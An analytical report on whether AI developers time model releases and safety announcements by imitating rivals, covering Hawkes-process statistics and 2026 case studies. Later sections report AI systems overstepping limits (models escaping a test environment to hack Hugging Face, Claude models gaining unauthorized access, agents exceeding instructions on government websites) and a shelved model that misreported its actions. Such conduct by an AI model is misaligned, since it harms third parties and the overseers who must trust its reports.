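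Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, let the baseline vary within the day. They studied 122 trading sessions of a Japanese stock-index contract in 2016, with about 2,090 price movements per session, and estimated an average branching ratio of 0.41. On April 28, when the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged, the estimate was 0.91 with a baseline that could bend only every two hours and 0.48 with a more flexible one. On a quieter day, the estimates were 0.62 and 0.46. Across all the sessions, only the more flexible model passed a goodness-of-fit test.

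Later work by Sornette's group also rejected values near 1. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, warned that mishandled trends, shocks and shifts can look like strong, lasting reactions. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that the estimate depended little on window length, contrary to reports that it approached 1 as windows grew. Sornette has taken one side of this dispute from the start, so the separate result from Omi and colleagues is especially useful.

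I think shifting baselines probably explain much of the apparent criticality. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which reviews the dispute before applying a Hawkes process to online chats, reaches the same conclusion. But a flexible baseline can also hide real reactions. In one of Sornette's 2026 simulations, the estimated baseline was free to follow a burst and rose to six times its true level, while the branching ratio during the burst was estimated at 0.90 instead of its true value of 1.35. The analyst has to decide how quickly outside conditions can change, and event times give only limited help.

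### The dispute over mass killings

Mass killings resemble flagship AI releases more closely in frequency, with only about two dozen a year. In 2015, Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a contagion model to American data in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*. They estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to at least 0.30 more, and that the raised risk lasted 13 days on average. For school shootings, the estimate was at least 0.22, also with an average of 13 days. Both results were statistically significant. They suspected that news coverage was the mechanism.

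Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek disputed this in their 2018 paper *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*. They found no significant evidence of short-term contagion and concluded that the clusters could be random.

By a rough calculation, if each killing triggered 0.30 others after an average delay of 13 days, monthly counts would have a dispersion ratio of about 1.5. Over eight years, chance alone would give a ratio between about 0.7 and 1.3 95% of the time. A contagion effect of that size should therefore usually be visible, so the failure to find one is some evidence against it, though it doesn't rule out a weaker effect.

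Even if researchers had agreed that mass killings cluster in time, that would not have shown that one killing leads to another. The season, or intense public attention to some other event, could make several people more likely to kill even if they never heard of each other's crimes. The dates of killings, like the dates of AI releases, don't record why anyone acted.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

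Records of planned dates would be the most useful evidence. If two companies scheduled launches for the same conference week before either made an announcement, the conference is a better explanation than imitation. If one company moved its date only after learning of the other's launch, imitation becomes much more likely. Since AI developers rarely publish their plans, researchers would need internal schedules or dated messages to early testers and business customers. Government officials who review models before release may also have such records.

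Suppose launches typically miss their planned dates by about 20 days in either direction, and a rival's launch brings the next one forward by 10 days on average. An analyst would need about 60 launches that followed a rival's launch and 60 that didn't to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Analysts could collect that many within a few years if companies share their planned dates, perhaps after a delay.

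An analyst could also add measured outside conditions, such as chip deliveries, conference dates, holidays and government approvals, to the model's baseline, then check whether rivals' launches still predicted one another. GovAI's coding of hundreds of releases suggests that this is practical, although its attributions are tentative because they rely on public information. Funding rounds need more care, because if a launch helps a rival raise money that speeds up the rival's next model, adjusting for funding would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

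Where conditions are hard to measure, a comparison company could help. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study that estimated how much similarity alone could explain by including a third person who had similar traits but no plausible influence on the person of interest. For AI, the comparison might be a developer that uses the same chips and research but sells to different customers. If OpenAI's launches followed that developer's as closely as they followed Anthropic's, a common cause would be a more likely explanation than imitation. It may be difficult to find a developer that OpenAI ignores.

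The remaining approach is to look for shocks that affect only one developer. If a data center fire delayed Anthropic's launch and OpenAI then changed its date, that would be evidence of imitation, provided the fire did not affect OpenAI in any other way. In the invented three-developer industry, B makes 2.5 releases a month, and each release by A directly triggers an average of 0.2 releases by B. Detecting this effect from B's monthly counts alone would take about 500 separate accidents that each prevented one release by A. Knowing B's planned dates would greatly reduce that number.

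### June 2026 as a test

Anthropic's withdrawal on June 12 looks at first like this kind of shock, because the government removed its best models on a date Anthropic did not choose. If rivals time their launches partly in response to Anthropic's, their behavior might have changed during the 19 days.

It is not clear whether the withdrawal of Fable 5 should have slowed rivals' releases or sped them up. A rival might have felt less pressure and taken longer to test its next model, or it might have hurried to win Anthropic's customers. Rivals had also already seen Fable 5 for three days, and withdrawing it could not undo what they had learned from the launch.

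The record is also too short. The five large American companies averaged 3.3 launches a month from January to July 2026, or about two in 19 days. At that rate, any given 19-day period has about a 13 percent chance of containing no launches, so even a halt by all five would have been weak evidence. Epoch AI's list has two launches in June and five in July, and neither count is unusual for an average of 3.3.

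The limits on OpenAI are a more serious problem because more data of the same kind would not solve it. The test requires the government's action to affect OpenAI only through Anthropic's absence from the market, but the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened the model to everyone eight days after Anthropic's models returned. An analyst with only the dates might conclude that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, when it may simply have been free to launch by then. Other American developers might also have held back a model for fear of similar treatment, even if officials never contacted them.

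Chinese developers would make a better comparison, since they did not need the US government's permission to launch at home. If their release plans changed between June 12 and July 1, and no Chinese holiday or regulation explained the change, Anthropic's absence would be a more plausible cause. Checking this would still require the release dates they had planned before June 12. It would also only show how Chinese companies respond to Anthropic, and OpenAI may respond differently.

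## Where the model's assumptions fit frontier releases and where they fail

Even if companies shared their planned dates, an analyst would still need a statistical model that fits how they release AI models. The standard Hawkes process fits only partly. Its assumption that a launch's influence fades over time reasonably describes how companies match a rival, but most of its other assumptions fail to some degree. Each failure can be fixed by adding parameters, but the record of launches is already too short for the basic model.

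With five developers, the basic model has at least 31 parameters: 5 baseline rates, 25 effects of each developer's launches on the rate of its own and every other developer's launches, and at least 1 decay rate. This count excludes any parameters added to correct the model's assumptions.

| Standard assumption | What happens with releases | Possible repair | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A triggered release is an additional one | Companies may only move a planned release | A kernel that later dips below zero | 1 |
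| Launches only raise the rate | A developer may need months before its next launch | Negative self-effects, or a baseline with more regular gaps | 0 or 1 |
| Effects add up without limit | Few developers have a finished model waiting | A ceiling on the rate | 1, or 5 if ceilings differ |
| The baseline is constant | Releases have become more frequent | A growth rate | 1, or 5 if growth rates differ |
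| Events have exact times | Most records give only the day | A model of daily counts | 0 or 1 |
| All events have equal weight | Flagships probably provoke more reactions | A separate strength for flagships | 1 |
| Reactions follow launches | Rivals often hear about a launch beforehand | A separate series of leaks and announced dates | 5 |

With all the repairs, the model would have 40 to 50 parameters. Epoch AI's list contains 89 launches by the five large American developers from January 2023 to July 2026.

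### Moved releases and extra releases

In a Hawkes process, every triggered event is one that would not otherwise have happened. But GPT-5.2 was coming anyway, and OpenAI reportedly only brought it forward by up to 20 days. If all reactions were like that, launches would bunch together while the yearly total stayed about the same. A fitted Hawkes process could still count the moved releases as extra ones.

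Counts over different lengths of time can help distinguish extra releases from moved ones. Extra releases raise the dispersion ratio more as the window gets longer, whereas moved releases raise it mainly in short windows. A shift of up to 20 days hardly affects a yearly count, because only releases planned for the first 20 days of January can move into the previous year. The real launches look slightly more like moved releases, since monthly counts were a little more even than expected by chance and close pairs were somewhat more common once September 2026 was included. Neither difference is large enough to show which explanation is right.

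One repair is a kernel that starts above zero and later dips below it, so that a launch raises rivals' release rates for a few weeks and then lowers them by the same total amount. This gets the yearly total about right, but the mechanism is slightly wrong because the dip follows every launch, even when no rival has moved a release forward. In reality, only a developer that has released its next model early has less to release later.

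### The lull after a developer's own launch

Lima notes that work on Hawkes processes usually assumes that an event never lowers the rate of later ones. This assumption is doubtful for a developer that has just launched a flagship model and may need months to build the next. It is more reasonable when the data include every version, not just flagships, because OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper models.

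Ignoring this lull after a developer's own launch could hide imitation completely. Suppose each launch adds an average of 0.4 launches by rivals and removes an average of 0.4 by the same developer, with both effects fading at the same speed. The two effects cancel in the combined intensity, so the pooled launch dates follow an ordinary Poisson process and show no sign that developers react to their rivals, as long as no developer's rate reaches zero.

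Allowing negative self-effects fixes this without adding parameters, or with one more if the lull has its own decay rate. The 2024 review by Laub and colleagues describes such a model, in which events lower the rate and a floor keeps it from going below zero. This makes the timing of events more regular. However, the floor means that events can no longer be treated as simple families, so the formulas for average family size and the share of triggered releases no longer apply.

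The renewal Hawkes process keeps the families but adds a shape parameter that lets the chance of a baseline event rise with the time since the last one. In an ordinary Hawkes process, that chance doesn't depend on the time since the last baseline event. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) tested the method on simulated records of 500 events each. Estimates of the baseline became less accurate as the branching ratio rose, because families overlapped and were hard to tell apart. At their 2025 rate, the five American developers would need about 15 years to make 500 launches.

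The clock in this model restarts after baseline events but not after triggered ones, which also does not fit AI releases. A developer that rushes out an AI model to match a rival must then build another, just as it would after a scheduled launch, so its clock should restart too.

### Several launches at once

Four developers launched models between September 1 and 3, 2026. Effects in a Hawkes process add up, so with a branching ratio of 0.4, those four launches would trigger an average of 1.6 direct reactions, and ten launches would trigger four. But developers can react only if they have a finished model to launch, which limits the number of reactions. This limit seems loose for lesser versions, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all launched something on September 21 or 22. It is probably much tighter for flagships.

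*SIR-Hawkes* (2017) introduces HawkesN, a version for processes with a finite number of possible events, such as a post spreading through a fixed group of users. It borrows from epidemic models, in which infections slow down as fewer people remain to catch the disease. This adds one parameter, the size of the group. But the number of events still possible in HawkesN only falls, while AI developers keep finishing new models, so it would suit a single burst of launches better than several years of them. For a longer record, a cap on each developer's release rate makes more sense.

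### Growth in the baseline

The same five developers made 10 launches in 2023 and 33 in 2025, so a constant baseline is wrong. The simplest fix is to multiply every baseline by *e*^(*gt*), where *t* is in years. If none of the growth came from imitation, *g* would be about 0.6. A single growth rate assumes that all five developers sped up equally, while giving each its own rate requires five parameters instead of one.

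A smoothly growing baseline doesn't capture temporary surges in releases caused by chips, conferences or government approvals. *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (2013) deals with a similar problem by combining self-excitation with a baseline that varies randomly. After an event, self-excitation keeps the rate high for a while, whereas a randomly varying rate may drop quickly. This approach adds only a few named parameters, but the analyst must also estimate the baseline in every period, and two or three launches a month provide very little information for that.

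### Days, previews and flagships

Knowing only the day of each launch is probably the least serious problem. The discrete-time Hawkes process in the 2024 review replaces the intensity with an expected count for each day, equal to the baseline plus the fading effects of launches on earlier days. It needs no extra parameters if the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, and one if they vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Its main drawback is that launches on the same day can't affect each other, so it would miss any reaction between OpenAI and Anthropic on February 5 or September 22, 2026.

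Another option is to keep the continuous model and treat the daily counts as incomplete information about exact times. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025) explains that the likelihood then has no usable formula, so analysts need methods based on simulation. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) found minimal bias with such a method in a model with two kinds of event, even when each interval contained about ten events. But each full simulated record contained about 8,400 events, which the five developers would take some 250 years to produce at their 2025 launch rate.

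Daily records are still much better than monthly ones. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (Aigner and Chavez-Demoulin, 2020) points out that combining events over long intervals can hide self-excitation. A reaction that takes ten days would often begin and end within a single month's count.

Previews are harder to model, because rivals could have reacted either to Claude Mythos Preview or to the public launch of Claude Fable 5 two months later. Treating each developer's previews as a separate series would double the number of series to ten and require 111 parameters, more than the 89 launches on the list. Assuming all previews have the same effect on every rival would add only one parameter, but nobody knows whether that assumption is true.

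The model needs a mark on each release to give flagships more influence than ordinary releases. In earthquake models, the expected number of aftershocks rises exponentially with magnitude, but a yes-or-no mark would be enough for releases. Suppose 20 of an industry's 84 yearly releases are flagships, each flagship directly triggers one release on average, and every other release triggers 0.2. The overall average is then 0.39, almost the same as the invented industry's 0.4, even though a flagship has five times the influence of an ordinary release.

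The extra parameter is easy to add, but the releases are hard to label reliably. Published counts already differ on which releases are major, and mislabeling even a few flagships could change the result. Laub and colleagues also warn that the usual numerical search for the best parameters has so far been unstable for models with marks.

### Reactions before a launch

In a Hawkes process, a launch can affect only later launches, but companies often know about a rival's launch in advance from leaks, shared customers or a conference date. Anthropic reportedly changed its launch time by 15 minutes on February 5, 2026. If it was responding to OpenAI's plan, a Hawkes model would get the direction of influence wrong, because it could treat Anthropic's earlier launch as a cause of OpenAI's but not the reverse.

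An analyst could add a series of leaks and announced dates and estimate how each developer responds to news about any of its rivals, which would add five parameters. The series would have included The Verge's report that GPT-5.2 was coming, which appeared several days before the launch. It would not include what companies learned privately, which may matter more. Once two companies are each planning around what they expect the other to do, the public order of events is a poor guide to who reacted to whom.

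### Modeling each developer's next launch

It may be better to start with a hazard model, which is simpler, than to keep repairing the Hawkes model. A hazard model describes the chance that a developer launches today, given that it hasn't launched since its previous release. Medical researchers use hazard models to study the time until a patient dies or relapses.

The two approaches are closely related. Aigner and Chavez-Demoulin show that, between one event and the next, a Hawkes process is already a hazard model with competing causes. The baseline and each earlier event contribute their own hazard, and these hazards add up to the intensity. A separate hazard model for each developer keeps this idea but allows the effects to combine in other ways. For example, developer *i* could have the hazard

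$$h_i(t) = b_i\,u_i^{\,k-1}\,e^{gt + r x_i}.$$

Here *uᵢ* is the time since the developer's own last launch, and *bᵢ* sets how often it launches. If *k* is above 1, the chance of a launch rises as time passes. The growth rate is *g*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if any rival has launched in the past seven days and 0 otherwise. The effect of a rival's launch is *r*, which is positive if developers respond by matching it and negative if they respond by waiting. With five developers, this model has 8 parameters: five values of *bᵢ*, plus *k*, *g* and *r*.

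This handles several of the problems. A developer's clock restarts after every launch, whatever prompted it. The rate can't fall below zero, and four rival launches in a week count the same as one. The analyst can also set *xᵢ* to 1 from the date of a credible leak instead of the launch.

This model doesn't fully solve the problem of moved releases. At 33 launches a year, each of the five developers launches about every 55 days. If one launches 10 days early and that restarts its clock, its later launches will also come about 10 days early on average, which adds roughly 0.18 of a release over the long run. This is realistic only if an early launch frees up staff to start on the next model sooner. Common causes can also still look like reactions, as they can in a Hawkes process.

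A long window also leaves few quiet periods for comparison. At the 2025 rate, some rival has launched within the past seven days about 40 percent of the time, and within the past 30 days almost 90 percent of the time.

Even with this small model, only strong reactions could be detected. By a rough calculation, a rival's launch would have to raise a developer's daily chance of launching by about 85 percent for the following week for a sample of 89 launches to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. At the 2025 launch rate, an effect that large would account for about a quarter of all launches.

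### How much a short record can show

The full Hawkes model is much harder to estimate. The 89 launches average about 18 per developer. If each launch by one developer triggers an average of 0.1 launches by a particular rival, its 18 launches would trigger only 1.8 by that rival in three and a half years. Even an analyst who knew what caused every launch would see no triggered launches about one time in six, and the typical error in the estimate would be about 0.07, nearly as large as the effect. In practice, the analyst doesn't know the causes and must estimate 25 such effects. If each pair of developers also has its own decay rate, as in one version that Lima describes, the number of parameters rises from 31 to 55.

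Short records can produce unusable fits even with a single series and three parameters. *Bootstrap Inference for Hawkes and General Point Processes* (2021) simulated records averaging about 50, 100 or 200 events. In the hardest case, the branching ratio was 0.2 and the average reaction delay equaled the average gap between events. Fits were unusable for 27 percent of the 50-event records and 13 percent of the 100-event records, either because the estimates implied an unstable process or because the search had not reached a proper maximum. With a branching ratio of 0.5 and the same delay, fewer than 1 percent of the 100-event records failed.

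The slow reactions in those cases are the relevant ones for AI, because the five American developers launched something every 11 days on average in 2025. A ten-day reaction would therefore take about as long as a typical gap between launches. The failures were much rarer in simulations with faster reactions.

Even among the usable fits, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the branching ratio could miss the true value too often. With 50 events and a branching ratio of 0.8, it contained the true value as little as 86.5 percent of the time. A bootstrap largely corrected this by simulating many new records from the fitted intensity, fitting the model to each one and using the spread of the results to set the interval. For short records the corrected intervals were often wider, which reflects the uncertainty more accurately but doesn't reduce it.

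*Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) is more encouraging. It found very little bias in the estimated branching ratio for records longer than about 200 to 400 events, unless the true value was close to 0 or 1. Near 0 the estimates were too high, because the standard model doesn't allow a negative branching ratio. This is a problem for an analyst testing for imitation, who needs to know what estimate to expect when there is none.

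A single estimate can be inaccurate even when bias is low. In the same tests, which used 3,000 events, errors in the branching ratio were mostly no larger than 0.1 for true values below 0.9. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of events, so with 89 launches they could reach about 0.6. An estimate of 0.4 would then be compatible with anything from no imitation to a process close to instability.

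With several series, the usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes large or numerous effects so that the model doesn't fit noise. *Learning Hawkes Processes from a Handful of Events* (Salehi, Trouleau and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that adjusts the penalty separately for each effect, and tests it on 50 simulated series with 15 to 500 events each. At 100 events per series, the method improved a combined score for finding the true links by about 20 percent over an earlier method that also made no assumption about the kernel's shape.

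They also applied both methods to the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, using 5,349 infections in 54 districts. The new method's strongest links joined neighboring districts, as expected for a disease that spreads through contact, while the earlier method's strongest links joined districts far apart. An analyst of AI launches has only 18 events per developer, compared with about 99 per district, and can't use geography to check whether the results are plausible.

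Regularization also works best when most possible effects are absent. In the simulations by Salehi and colleagues, only about 8 percent of the possible links existed, but five companies that watch each other closely may well have nearly all of them. A more suitable restriction would give every developer the same effect on itself and the same effect on each rival, which would cut the Hawkes model from 31 parameters to 8. The model could then be used to estimate roughly whether rivals react to each other in general, but not whether OpenAI reacts more to Anthropic or to Google.

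### A published model of AI patents

In the nearest published work, *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) applied a Hawkes process to patents to study whether AI inventions and public interest in AI affect each other. They counted AI patents in eight areas of technology, such as speech, vision and hardware, using a classifier's results for 7.1 million American patent documents published from 2014 to 2023. They measured public interest with a monthly index that combined Google search data for 20 AI-related terms.

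Their model uses a Hawkes process for the eight patent series and a separate component for the search index. Adjustable links let patents affect searches, searches affect patents, or both. They trained it on data up to 2021, used 2022 to choose among versions, refitted the chosen version with 2022 data added, and tested it on 2023. The comparison models included a plain Hawkes process, a Hawkes process that also used past searches, and several standard forecasting models for the search index.

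| Model | Typical error in monthly patent counts | Error in the search index |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled-NeuralHP | 471 | 0.295 |
| The same model with no links | 471 | 0.295 |
| Plain Hawkes process | 532 | – |
| Hawkes process with past searches | 673 | – |
| Best standard model of searches | – | 0.295 |

The improvement over the plain Hawkes process looks useful, but it was measured over only 12 test months. The 95 percent interval for the difference in error runs from −61 to 167, so the two models could be equally accurate. The links between patents and searches can't explain the improvement, because the version without them did just as well. Letting searches affect patents made the patent forecasts worse.

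The model did better on 60 artificial datasets with known links. It scored 0.73 out of 1 at finding the effects of inventions on public response, compared with 0.39 for a standard linear model. The method can therefore find links when they exist in data like these, but there was little sign that the links helped with forecasting in the real patent and search data.

Rafe and Das also tested whether the relationship changed around four AI milestones in 2022, including the launch of ChatGPT, and ran the same test on the eight months of that year without a milestone. February, which had no milestone, showed the strongest sign of a change, and ChatGPT's month ranked eleventh out of twelve. The same check would be useful for frontier releases. If rivals seem to speed up as much after randomly chosen dates as after real launches, the apparent reaction is probably an artifact.

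The patent results provide little evidence about imitation between developers. The eight series represent technologies, so an effect of one on another could occur within a single company. Companies also don't choose a patent's publication date the way they choose a launch date. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date and grants patents on its own schedule, so a company couldn't bring a patent forward to answer a rival's launch next week, as it could with a finished model.

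## The timing of safety announcements across developers

Safety announcements cluster much more clearly than model releases do. On September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies called for slower development within nine hours of one another. But most of the clustered announcements were statements, which a company can publish almost as soon as it decides to. Companies halted training much less often, and none clearly copied a rival's halt.

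### Kinds of announcement

Safety announcements differ greatly in what they cost a company, so it helps to sort them before comparing dates.

| Kind | What the company does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes rules for testing and handling dangerous capabilities | Critics can hold it to the rules |
| Incident disclosure | Reports that its models did something unauthorized | Embarrassment, possible legal trouble |
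| Pause | Stops some training or testing for a time | Lost time and idle computers |
| Shelved release | Drops a planned launch | Lost sales |
| Call for restraint | Says the industry should slow down or accept outside checks | Usually little |

Government summits explain much of the timing of safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, because they gave companies shared deadlines. OpenAI (2023) described its approach to the most serious risks on October 26, 2023, a few days before a British summit on the same subject. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, four days before a summit in Seoul. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit opened. Imitation may have affected the frameworks' content more than their timing, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December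 2023 used risk thresholds much as Anthropic's policy had three months earlier.

Laws can now also set shared deadlines. In May 2026, OpenAI published another framework explaining how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). If a rival published a similar document that month, the law would be a more likely reason than imitation of OpenAI.

### July to November 2026

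Each later announcement has four possible explanations. Two of them, a common shock and imitation, also apply to releases. The third is that the company is responding to a rival, as in imitation, but the rival openly asked for a response. The fourth is that the company decided independently, based on its own circumstances.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face | Independent decision |
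| July 28 | Employees of several developers publish a joint letter | Answer to an invitation to sign |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Imitation, through learning |
| August 18 | OpenAI describes its first training pause | Independent decision |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes its own temporary pauses | Common shock, perhaps with some imitation |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes an essay, and three other company heads agree | Answer to an invitation |
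| September 25 | OpenAI pauses training again | Independent decision |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Independent decision |
| October 15 | Anthropic describes its embedded evaluators | Independent decision |
| Mid-November | OpenAI names its embedded assessors | Answer to an invitation |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay | Independent decision |

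### The summer's incidents

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before, which limited OpenAI's control over the date and can explain the timing without any announcement by a rival.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed a week later. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but does not ask any company to pause. A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved that day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. An analyst who recorded the letter as a separate statement by each of these employers would count four simultaneous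 events instead of one.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI, at least, knew the letter was coming. Altman told reporters in Washington that the company had participated in its "language," according to notes that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*. When companies have worked on a statement together, a short gap between their endorsements doesn't measure how quickly they respond to each other.

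Nolan also writes that the incidents prompted the letter. They probably helped it gather signatures, but the letter is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention the incidents. I suspect the organizers started earlier, because a week would have been a short time to draft a letter and get more than 1,100 people at rival companies to sign it.

Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 is the best evidence in the sequence that one developer's announcement changed another's. The company reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the investigation that found them. This seems credible, since a company gains little by admitting that a rival's report made it check its own records. Without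 OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic would presumably have published later or not at all. The response took nine days and was a case of learning, because OpenAI's report showed Anthropic what to look for.

### The first pauses

OpenAI's first pause is hard to date. Altman mentioned it on a podcast in late July, and news outlets described his remark differently. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reported that OpenAI had paused testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a pause in training, and Semafor wrote that the company had stopped training the model involved.

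OpenAI published its formal account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on August 18. Immediately after the incident, it had stopped some uses of its most capable models inside its research systems. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began.

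The two main reasons OpenAI gave for its halt were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework. Both reasons concern OpenAI's own models, and no rival in this sequence had yet announced a halt that it could copy, so the best reading is that OpenAI decided independently.

There are other explanations. Nolan quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who suggested that the pauses were a success for the employees' letter. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI, and reproduced a Sanders post dated August 10. Neither the letter nor the threat could have caused the measures OpenAI took right after the incident. Either might have affected how long the pause lasted, or OpenAI's decision to publish a full account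 of it, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

On August 31, Anthropic described its own measures, 13 days after OpenAI did. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, so a pause of several weeks almost certainly began before OpenAI's post of August 18, though Anthropic could still have been reacting to Altman's podcast remark. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented the measures as Anthropic doing the same as its rival.

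The better explanation is that similar tests had gone wrong at both companies. In addition to Anthropic's three incidents, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. OpenAI probably also had some influence, because Anthropic wrote that it had learned from the Hugging Face disclosure where to strengthen its test environments. But this reaction to a rival's accident doesn't show that Anthropic would have reacted to a rival's restraint. A statistical model would need separate data on incidents and pauses to distinguish these two effects.

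The same post revealed that in April Anthropic had frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to repair them. The freeze happened about three months before the Hugging Face disclosure, but an analyst who dated it by its announcement would place it just after OpenAI's pause and might mistake it for a response.

### Nine hours on September 12

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events on the day of Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development:

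| Time (US Eastern) | Statement |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes the essay |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, who heads the company formerly called xAI, writes "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agrees on the need to "pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, says the essay points the right way |

Chance can't explain this. If each of the other three made such a statement about once a month at random, the probability that all three would do so in a given nine-hour period is about two in a million. A statistical test is unnecessary anyway because the replies name the essay they are answering, which is a kind of evidence that release dates never provide.

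In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, called on governments to require the same of its rivals, and publicly proposed that companies coordinate on pacing. The replies therefore show that other leaders will agree with such a proposal when asked publicly. They are weaker evidence that leaders would respond at all if a company quietly decided to slow down.

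The essay clearly determined when these statements were made, but it probably changed few minds. Altman had already said in July that the industry might have to pace development, and a few days before the essay, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body on July 14. Musk's reply was more surprising because, as Berkowitz notes, Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, although *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had raised similar safety concerns for years.

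Outside pressure probably made agreement easier. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, mentions an Anthropic employee who had resigned days earlier and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly supporting safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. This pressure was a common shock to all four leaders, which helps explain why they agreed. The essay explains why they did so that Saturday.

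Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined the invitation, saying each company should make sure its own models are safe. Yet Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter along with dozens of colleagues. Whether Meta called for restraint in 2026 depends on who speaks for the company, and an analyst who recorded only supportive statements would miss its refusal.

Developers had replied quickly to such proposals before. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes an OpenAI statement that came about a week after a similar one from Anthropic. Within two days of Hassabis proposing the standards body, an Anthropic co-founder called the plan "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

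### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while using federal government websites. Hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI also expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

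OpenAI's own incidents are a simpler explanation for the pause than a delayed answer to Amodei, though Altman had endorsed pacing 13 days earlier. The incidents are consistent with the gap of hours between the two announcements, and OpenAI had already paused once after an incident, before the essay. Altman's endorsement may still have made a second pause harder to avoid, because critics were watching for a gap between words and actions. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, had dared both companies on the night of the essay to slow down without waiting for the government.

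Three days after the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized tasks, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

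OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have been an independent decision. OpenAI dropped the planned launch within a week of Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5, which is a counterexample to the idea that competition always pulls releases forward. Cancelling was easier than usual, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models the previous week, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The gap in its schedule was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to *AI #195*, a later issue of thezvi's newsletter.

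The pause and the shelved release both involved models that went beyond their assigned tasks, so the same weakness could have caused both. If so, two announcements by one company in four days are weak evidence that one safety announcement triggers another.

### The spread of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside safety experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Their use is the clearest case of a specific practice spreading from one developer to another. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them, and Huamani reported that OpenAI had made the same commitment by September 16.

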